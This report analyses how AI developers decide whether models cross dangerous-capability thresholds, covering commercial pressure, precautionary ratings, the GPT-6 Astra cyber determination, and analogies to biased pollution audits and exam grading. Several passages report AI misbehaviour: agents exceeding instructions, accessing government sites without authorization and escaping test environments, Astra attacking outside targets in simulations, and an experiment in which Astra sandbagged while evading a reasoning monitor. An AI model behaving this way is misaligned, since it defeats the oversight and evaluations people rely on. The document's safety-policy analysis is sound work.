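Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of rapid self-improvement who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra finds the case for acceleration persuasive but also wants far more concrete evidence made public. Some critics doubt that METR can serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Zvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and thought Congress should seek the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

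Evidence from other companies gives some reason for caution about the size of the effect. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI later published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress on a metric similar to METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, where tasks are messier. Anthropic's pace may still have doubled, since the companies may differ. But if progress on open-ended work has been slower than on gradable tasks, a doubling on the index could mean less than a doubling in overall capability. Rodriguez notes that benchmarks can also understate progress, because AI has been solving famous mathematical problems while its scores on mathematics benchmarks have barely accelerated.

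### What the verdict changed

Anthropic's policy sets out plans for this case, but crossing the threshold did not oblige the company to stop training or withhold a model. Anthropic intends to reach what it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development activity and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, both human and AI. It explained the need for this in the prospectus, warning that as Claude takes on more of the work, the company could lose sight of processes that people may then find hard to understand or control.

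The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of whether its models pursue the goals it intended. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Future risk reports are to describe progress on these plans, subject to external review.

These consequences fit Zvi's description of the February rewrite as a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause. Under the old policy, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have meant months of delay. Crossing the threshold now mainly adds to what Anthropic is supposed to build and report, and much of that work would also be sensible at 1.9.

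This reduces the consequences of answering "above", which may have made the November determination easier to reach. It also means the public can learn little from the determination about how Anthropic will behave. In the filing, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and still assessing the data. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

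On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position relative to the policy and new steps on safety and security. Anthropic said again in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more on acceleration soon, but it does not appear to have released the report by early December.

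## Commercial pressure and what is known of its effect

OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "above" in the autumn of 2026, so commercial pressure doesn't always determine the verdict. Its strength depends on what each verdict costs the company and on how people judge close cases in which they have an interest. The companies have disclosed a fair amount about the costs. The best evidence about how people judge such cases comes from factory inspections in India and school exams in New York.

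### What an "above" verdict costs

Astra is the best-documented case of the commercial consequences of a borderline determination. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it began rolling the model out about a month later (Fortune, 2026). A month is a long time when models improve as fast as SWE-Bench Pro scores suggest.

On 18 August, many workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure environments that OpenAI now required. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company spending $100 million to run such models would spend roughly another $20 million on monitoring.

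OpenAI also planned to release Astra's most advanced cyber functions to only a small group of testers at first. It warned other customers that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of those customers could go to a competitor.

The verdict did not cause all of that summer's disruption. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the company attributed its "great cost and delays" to new security standards without separating the costs due to the break-in from those due to Astra. It would have had to pay for much of the security work even if it had placed Astra below the threshold.

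Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. In two cases from 2025, developers took precautions without keeping the model off the market. According to Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Anthropic added protections against misuse and theft for Claude Opus 4, and Google sped up its work on safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off an early warning for cyberattacks.

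OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It did not give a figure or link the pause to a capability threshold. It was arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to stress the disadvantage of acting alone, but the claim is plausible.

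### What a false "below" costs

The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of what a false "below" determination might cost a developer, although nobody has established that one caused the break-in. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the attack. That is 4 to 15 times the maximum penalty for a single SB 53 violation. OpenAI also had to rebuild much of its research security, and California sued it.

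Damage to a company's reputation is harder to value in money. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that, about a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of the leading AI companies to stop development. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety, said the company was still very far from back to normal.

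An "above" determination hurts the developer immediately and with certainty, while a false "below" hurts it only if the model causes harm and someone traces that harm to the company. Under the expected-loss rule, this difference widens the gap between the developer's interests and society's. The break-in shows, however, that the developer's own share of the loss can be large.

### Exceptions for competition

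Some frameworks allow a developer to relax the requirements that follow from an "above threshold" finding when a competitor is less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

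Anthropic's 2026 policy makes its promises to delay depend on its competitors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay as needed if it has or will soon have a model over its research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

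The company argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's pause in August is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since a leading developer did slow down by itself for some weeks. It is unclear whether one could do so for a year.

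These exceptions make it easier for a developer to admit that a model is above a capability threshold, but they shift the commercial pressure to its judgment of whether a rival is close and how good that rival's safeguards are. The developer usually has worse information for this judgment than it has about its own models. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in.

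### Reasons to answer "above"

An "above" verdict can be good publicity. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also reported a perfect score on a test of writing exploits, which a security team might see as a reason to use the model. The Insider notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares in the United States, and that both emphasized the speed of progress along with its risks. This doesn't show that either company leaned towards "above" to impress anyone. OpenAI also restricted access to the functions that made Astra newsworthy, which is some evidence against a publicity motive.

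Selling shares also creates legal pressure, because US securities law can make a company liable to investors for material misstatements or omissions in the documents it uses to sell them. A company that may have crossed a threshold therefore has a reason to disclose it. Anthropic moved from a general warning to a determination over three filings, which is consistent with either this pressure or a change in the evidence. Investors can also sue over exaggeration, so companies have a reason to make a statement they can defend, which need not be that the threshold has been crossed.

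Evaluators may also fear that someone will prove them wrong. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, and colleagues can object earlier. Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns among its researchers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont adds that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to be more accountable, so caution may also have been politically useful.

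A developer may accept restrictions that no threshold requires. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it released a safer version of its Mythos model in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive described that release as "deliberately more conservative".

### Deliberate understatement and motivated reasoning

Because there is pressure in both directions, a list of motives can't establish which way close calls lean. How a motive affects a verdict also matters. In deliberate understatement, the people in charge believe the model is over the threshold but report that it is under, or they avoid a test that would reveal the truth. In motivated reasoning, honest people examine ambiguous evidence and apply a stricter standard to the evidence they would prefer not to see.

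Repeating a test only when the result is alarming can halve the chance that a borderline model is judged to be above the threshold. Suppose a model is so close to the threshold that any careful test has a 50% chance of indicating "above". An evaluator who accepts the first result will answer "above" half the time. Another evaluator accepts a reassuring first result but repeats the test after an alarming one, in case something went wrong, and reports the second result. That evaluator will answer "above" only 25% of the time, even though every test was sound and every report accurate. If the model were far over the threshold and each test had a 99% chance of indicating "above", the same habit would lower the rate only to 98%.

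Anthropic's follow-up conversations about Claude Opus 4.6 were one-sided in this way, and the company had a reasonable explanation for them, as the evaluator in the example would.

Penalties should deter a liar more than someone who sincerely believes the convenient answer. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite work by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. They also describe two comparisons from credit rating. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by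 investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Both comparisons suggest that financial interest affects judgment, but the interest was not randomly assigned in either, so the teams and agencies may have differed in other ways.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues used random assignment to study environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

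The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings;
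- in the second year, an auditor's fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit and 7% above it, while the engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

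The re-checks were essential to the finding because a cluster just below a limit can have an innocent cause. A factory that wants to save money may clean up just enough to comply, but then the engineers would have found the same cluster. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new arrangements reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen the firm. The improvement therefore came from the arrangements and not from better auditors.

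The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. The accuracy payments probably helped, because reported pollution in that group jumped just when the payments began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Re-checks alone, for example, would give auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate if a factory could still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

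This is strong causal evidence that control over an evaluator's income can bias results near a limit. But it is mostly evidence of deliberate understatement, because an auditor who invents a reading has no ambiguous evidence to misjudge.

### The New York Regents exams

The exams offer a closer parallel to motivated reasoning. New York high school students need to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate, and for years teachers at their own schools graded them. The main pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100. The rules required teachers to grade maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but not if they scored 65. The procedure was therefore as one-sided as the evaluator's habit in the calculation above.

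In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million exams taken between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to estimate how many papers should have fallen just short. Teachers had raised about 44% of those papers to a pass, or roughly 6% of all exams. They changed scores only upward, and in maths and science they typically stopped adding points exactly at the pass mark, though some may have thought they were correcting grading errors.

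Dee and colleagues looked for an institutional incentive that would explain why teachers raised near-miss exam scores and did not find one. Teachers raised 60% of near-miss papers before the authorities began judging schools by their exam results, and 42% afterwards. In a randomized trial that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting performance targets, teachers raised 41% of these papers in schools offered the bonus and 44% in the others. The researchers concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, and that doing so had become a cultural norm. The practice tended to persist in departments where the same teachers stayed.

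Leniency made students on the margin about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, apparently because some moved on without learning the basics.

Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011. That May, the state's Board of Regents banned schools from re-scoring papers that fell just below the pass mark. New York City then moved grading to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked the papers. Some schools made this change a year before the rest, which helps separate the effects of the two reforms.

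| June exams | Near-miss papers raised, schools that centralized first | Near-miss papers raised, other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, re-scoring banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central grading in the first group only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | no sign of manipulation | no sign of manipulation |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and central grading removed the rest. Dee and colleagues say they can't tell whether central grading alone would have been enough, because no school tried it without the ban.

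If AI evaluators behave like these teachers, removing financial rewards for a "below" verdict would not be enough. An evaluator with no bonus at stake may still want to spare colleagues a delay after a year of work on a model.

### How far the comparison holds

AI developers resemble the factories and schools in that their thresholds divide results sharply, their measurements leave room for judgment, and their evaluators often have ties to people who want a particular answer. The conflict of interest is in one respect worse than in Gujarat, where a factory at least had to hire an outside auditor. Newman and colleagues objected that Google alone had decided how to determine its cyber threshold, whether Gemini had crossed it, and what to do about it. Their objection concerns who made these decisions and doesn't show that Google's answer was wrong.

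The comparison is weaker in other respects. AI developers write their own thresholds and can revise them, whereas the factories did not set the legal limit for particles and the teachers did not set the pass mark. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its research threshold twice and its threshold for novel weapons once. In the July change, it specified that the research threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up the work but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. That may be a good reason, but the revisions mean that verdicts from different dates do not always apply the same threshold.

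AI capability determinations also have no known true value to check them against, whereas engineers could remeasure a chimney, and 1.6 million scores formed a curve smooth enough to reveal the missing papers. A second team testing an AI model has to make its own contestable choices about tasks, elicitation and wording, as the first did, so a disagreement doesn't show which team is biased.

There are also too few determinations to show whether results cluster just below thresholds, as they did in Gujarat. A biology trial came in at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, and an estimate of research acceleration was also 1.97 against 2. But people discuss these two figures because they are close, so they do not show how results are distributed overall. Anthropic also published a score for Opus 4.6 that was just over one of its marks.

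It is unclear whether anyone has measured the bias in AI capability determinations. METR's reviews examine the reasoning behind particular verdicts but do not estimate how often developers err in their own favour. The studies of auditors and teachers make such a bias plausible, but their figures of 29% and 44% can't be applied to AI.

Counting verdicts would not settle the question soon. Suppose impartial evaluators would divide close calls evenly between "above" and "below". By chance, they would still answer "below", the verdict that favours developers, in at least 8 of 10 cases about 5% of the time. Reliably detecting a developer tendency to answer "below" in 70% of close calls would take nearly 50 comparable cases, and researchers would first need to establish that an even split was the right standard.

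## Calls made on the cautious side

Several verdicts are evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that developers judge a model to be below a threshold whenever they can. Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly applied a threshold's safeguards to models they had not shown to be over it. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra in its highest tier even though it could have argued for a lower one.

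### How precaution shifts the burden of proof

Under precautionary treatment, a developer must apply extra safeguards unless it can show that the model is under the threshold. When the evidence is thin, it must therefore apply them, whereas a developer that waits for evidence of danger can release the model without them.

On the invented test of 100 tasks with a threshold of 50%, a developer that wants to be 95% sure of its verdict can conclude that a model is over the threshold only if the model solves at least 59 tasks, and can rule this out only if the model solves 41 or fewer. If the model solves between 42 and 58 tasks, a developer that waits for proof of danger adds no extra safeguards, while one that waits for proof of safety adds all of them.

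Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a standard meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, without deciding whether the model needed it.

OpenAI took a similar approach two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of High in that domain, but it activated the High safeguards anyway. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the product without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI gave the same reason for treating gpt-5-thinking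 as High.

OpenAI also scores its biology tests cautiously. It counts a model's refusal to answer a question as a success, because the model may be more capable than its answers show. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this rule raises Astra's result on a test of practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%. The threshold for that test is 80%, so Astra exceeds it only because refusals count as successes.

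A developer that classifies a model as a precaution still has discretion, because it decides how small a risk it must show before it has "ruled out" a threshold. Precaution can also leave it unclear for a long time whether the model has the capability. Fourteen months after ChatGPT Agent's release, OpenAI was still treating its leading model, Astra, as High in biology as a precaution, and noted in the system card that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level. The safeguards are the same either way, but a government preparing for biological attacks would want to know whether novices can use these models to make a weapon.

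A company's promise that applies only once a model has "reached" a level may not apply to a model that the company treats as if it had. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic nevertheless made no formal finding that the model had passed the threshold. A commenter on the article's forum version asked whether this meant that the company had technically not broken an earlier commitment.

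### Determinations from 2025 and 2026

The following determinations come mostly from the system cards that developers publish with their models.

| Model and date | Domain | Verdict | Stated reason | Safeguards or other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | chemical and biological weapons | treated as needing AI Safety Level 3 | could not clearly rule out the risk | stronger protection against misuse and theft |
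| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | biology and chemistry | treated as High | precaution, without definitive evidence | refusals, expert review of flagged requests |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | chemical and biological weapons | early warning, but not placed at the Critical Capability Level | technical knowledge relevant to some weapons scenarios | additional safeguards |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | biology and chemistry | treated as High | precaution, without definitive evidence | High safeguards for biology |
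| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | cybersecurity | below High, with a crossing expected soon | not consistent enough for large-scale attacks | existing safeguards, expanded monitoring |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | cybersecurity | treated as High | passed all three screening tests | High safeguards against misuse |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | below AI R&D-4 | mainly the staff survey | a sabotage report, as a precaution |
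| Astra, 7 August 2026 | cybersecurity | Critical not ruled out | strong early results and expert assessments | pause on work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | cybersecurity | Critical | working attacks on hardened software | monitoring, restricted access to advanced functions |
| Astra, September 2026 | biology and chemistry | treated as High, below Critical | passed three of four High tests and no Critical tests | High safeguards for biology |
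| Astra, September 2026 | AI self-improvement | below High | debugging score under the threshold | none required for this domain |
| Anthropic's models, November 2026 | AI research | above | expected pace of progress | plans for closer monitoring of development |

OpenAI made most of these determinations, so they are better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry. They are also prominent cases, not a random sample, so their proportions can't be used to estimate how often evaluators decide close calls as "above".

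OpenAI has since extended precautionary treatment to smaller models. In May 2026, it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both cybersecurity and biology, a first for its Instant models. In September, it did the same with GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest model, even though Luna passed only two of the four High tests in biology, one of them narrowly (38.6% against a threshold of 36.4%). Luna's predecessor had received the same rating, which suggests that High has become the default for new OpenAI models in biology.

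### From "below" to "High" in cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings changed between November 2025 and February 2026, and the test results behind the change were very close.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid detection. It chose a benchmark for each skill. A model that failed any benchmark was below High, but one that passed all three might still be below High, because the tests left out much of what makes a real attack difficult.

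OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) places the model below the High threshold. The model completed six simulated network attacks and part of a seventh, but failed an eighth. It also fell short of the threshold on professional hacking challenges and on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI reasoned that a pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with large-scale attacks.

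OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was below High. It also recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards, and asked the company to consider whether cyber harm could occur in ways the framework did not cover. The screening method is weak on this last point because its three skills come from past attacks, and an attacker who can cheaply run a model thousands of times might not need every run to be reliable.

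Irregular also tested Codex-Max, which solved none of its six hard challenges and 9 of its 17 medium ones, slightly worse than GPT-5. OpenAI's own tests had shown a large improvement, which the company attributed to compaction. This technique lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Irregular had access to compaction but did not have time to experiment with it extensively. Its result supported "below", but weak elicitation may partly explain that result.

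Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI said that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. Even if all 102 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two models also performed equally well on the hacking challenges.

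OpenAI was cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, although critics disputed whether it had applied all the required safeguards. Its reason, that it could not rule out High capability, applied almost as well to GPT-5.2-Codex. The older model may have been below the threshold, but a CVE-Bench score 3 points lower was weak evidence for ruling out that it was above it.

### The Astra determination

OpenAI evaluated Astra for only a few days before concluding, on the night of 6 August 2026, that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day, it announced this conclusion and the pause on work that did not meet its new security requirements. It also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, and promised to test the model's capabilities with government agencies and AI safety organizations.

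The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

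OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on widely used, hardened software. They gave it a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

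The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, compared with 6 for Sol. But neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

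An evaluator who wanted to answer "below" could have relied on Irregular's result, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, or that nobody had demonstrated exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI's plain-language account of the verdict refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" and does not mention severity.

The outside testing was narrower than the August announcement had suggested. OpenAI reports results from only one outside tester, Irregular, in the system card's section on cyber capability. The UK's AISI tested Astra's behavior and how easy it was to monitor, but did not have time to finish all its monitoring tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biological knowledge, and four private companies looked for ways around the safeguards.

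According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after the Critical verdict. After the first small group of testers, other vetted defenders were to get the advanced cybersecurity functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

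After the "above" verdict, OpenAI still had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The four companies found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. AISI's results were more worrying. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The Safety Advisory Group recommended release and the company's leaders approved it, so OpenAI decided internally whether the safeguards were adequate, as it had with capability.

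### Caution, readiness and publicity

A developer may answer "above" because it is concerned about the risk, because its safeguards are ready and the verdict will add little burden, or because the announcement will attract attention. These motives can coexist, but they would lead to different timing.

A truly cautious evaluator should sometimes reach an "above" verdict when it is inconvenient, and the August announcement fits that pattern. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra before the model was ready for release, and many projects had to wait for secure environments. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution", though an employee's praise is weak evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least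 three times in the preceding three weeks. A reassuring verdict would have been hard to defend in public after those escapes. No comparable incident preceded the precautions for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The readiness explanation fits many of the other dates. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the new standard when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need it. The protections were in place when Claude Opus 4 came out. OpenAI described its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025 and applied that rating to ChatGPT Agent in July. In cybersecurity, the advisory group called for faster work on safeguards in November 2025, and the first High rating came the following February.

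A careful developer would also prepare safeguards before it needed them, so this order of events does not reveal the motive. Comparing similar models that received different verdicts would be more informative. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that product's system card, argues that the agent performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High three months earlier. The gap between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex was also small. In both pairs, the later model got the stricter rating, after OpenAI had more time to prepare. However, ChatGPT Agent could also take actions on a computer, which may have justified more caution even if its test scores were similar.

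The verdict may also have placed little burden on OpenAI because the requirements were vague. The *ChatGPT Agent* commentary notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had put the security controls for High models in place, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had.

Caution is easier to tell apart from readiness in the Astra case than in the earlier ones. OpenAI took precautions on 7 August, when its safeguards were not ready, so readiness cannot explain that step. But it waited 25 days to make the formal finding, and announced it together with the conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. A formal Critical finding in early August would have triggered the framework's requirement to halt development. The company instead said only that it could not rule out Critical, which allowed it to continue the Astra work that met its new rules. It also gathered more evidence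 during those weeks, so it had a legitimate reason to wait.

Publicity explains how OpenAI announced its cautious decisions better than it explains the decisions themselves. OpenAI gave the August news to Axios first, and it briefed reporters on the Critical finding two days before the release. Caution can also improve a company's reputation. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT Agent decision as a model for other developers. But OpenAI passed up a similar opportunity with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called its most cyber-capable release and still placed below High. A desire for attention also doesn't explain why it gave routine High ratings to its small, cheap models.

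Of the three explanations, readiness fits the most dates, but only real caution, perhaps strengthened by outside scrutiny, explains the burdens OpenAI accepted in August.

### Errors that a system card cannot reveal

Cautious verdicts do not show how often developers make the opposite mistake. Readers of a system card cannot tell a false "below" from a correct one, and the error would become apparent only if someone retested the model or the model caused harm. The "below" verdicts in the table could therefore include errors that nobody has noticed.

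Astra's biology rating shows how uncertain such a verdict can be. OpenAI placed the model below Critical because it missed the threshold on all four tests in a new set. On a test of predicting how well modified viral shells will package genetic material, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Most of its misses were wider. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It chose them partly through internal discussion, and for three of the four it also surveyed 14 outside experts. Surveying different experts might have led to different thresholds.

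A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this kind of covert underperformance.

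Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result does not show that it held back in its real capability tests. If a model did hold back, only the "below" verdicts would be in doubt, because a model can hide an ability but cannot produce a working exploit that is beyond it.

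## Outside ratings and critiques of published evaluations

Outsiders can rarely test a model before release, so they mostly judge developers by what the developers publish. Some raters grade a company's overall safety practices or its safety framework, while others check whether its evaluation reports support its conclusions. A good grade for practices or a framework doesn't show that the company placed a particular model on the correct side of a threshold.

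### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best.

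The evidence comes from company documents, press reports, outside research and a 35-question survey. The survey is the companies' main opportunity to add information, and five of the nine answered it. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra determination.

FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can base a risk assessment grade mainly on elicitation while another barely counts it. FLI averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades, and keeps the individual grades confidential.

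| Company | Index overall, December 2025 | Index overall, July 2026 | Index, risk assessment | Index, safety frameworks | Framework score from SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | not scored |
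| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | not scored |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | not scored |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | not scored |

The two domain columns are from July 2026, and the last column comes from a separate study, discussed below.

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is itself borderline. Its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and FLI still lists the grade as C+ in one sentence of its text. If all seven experts had graded every domain, three or four of them could have restored the C+ by each raising one domain grade by one step.

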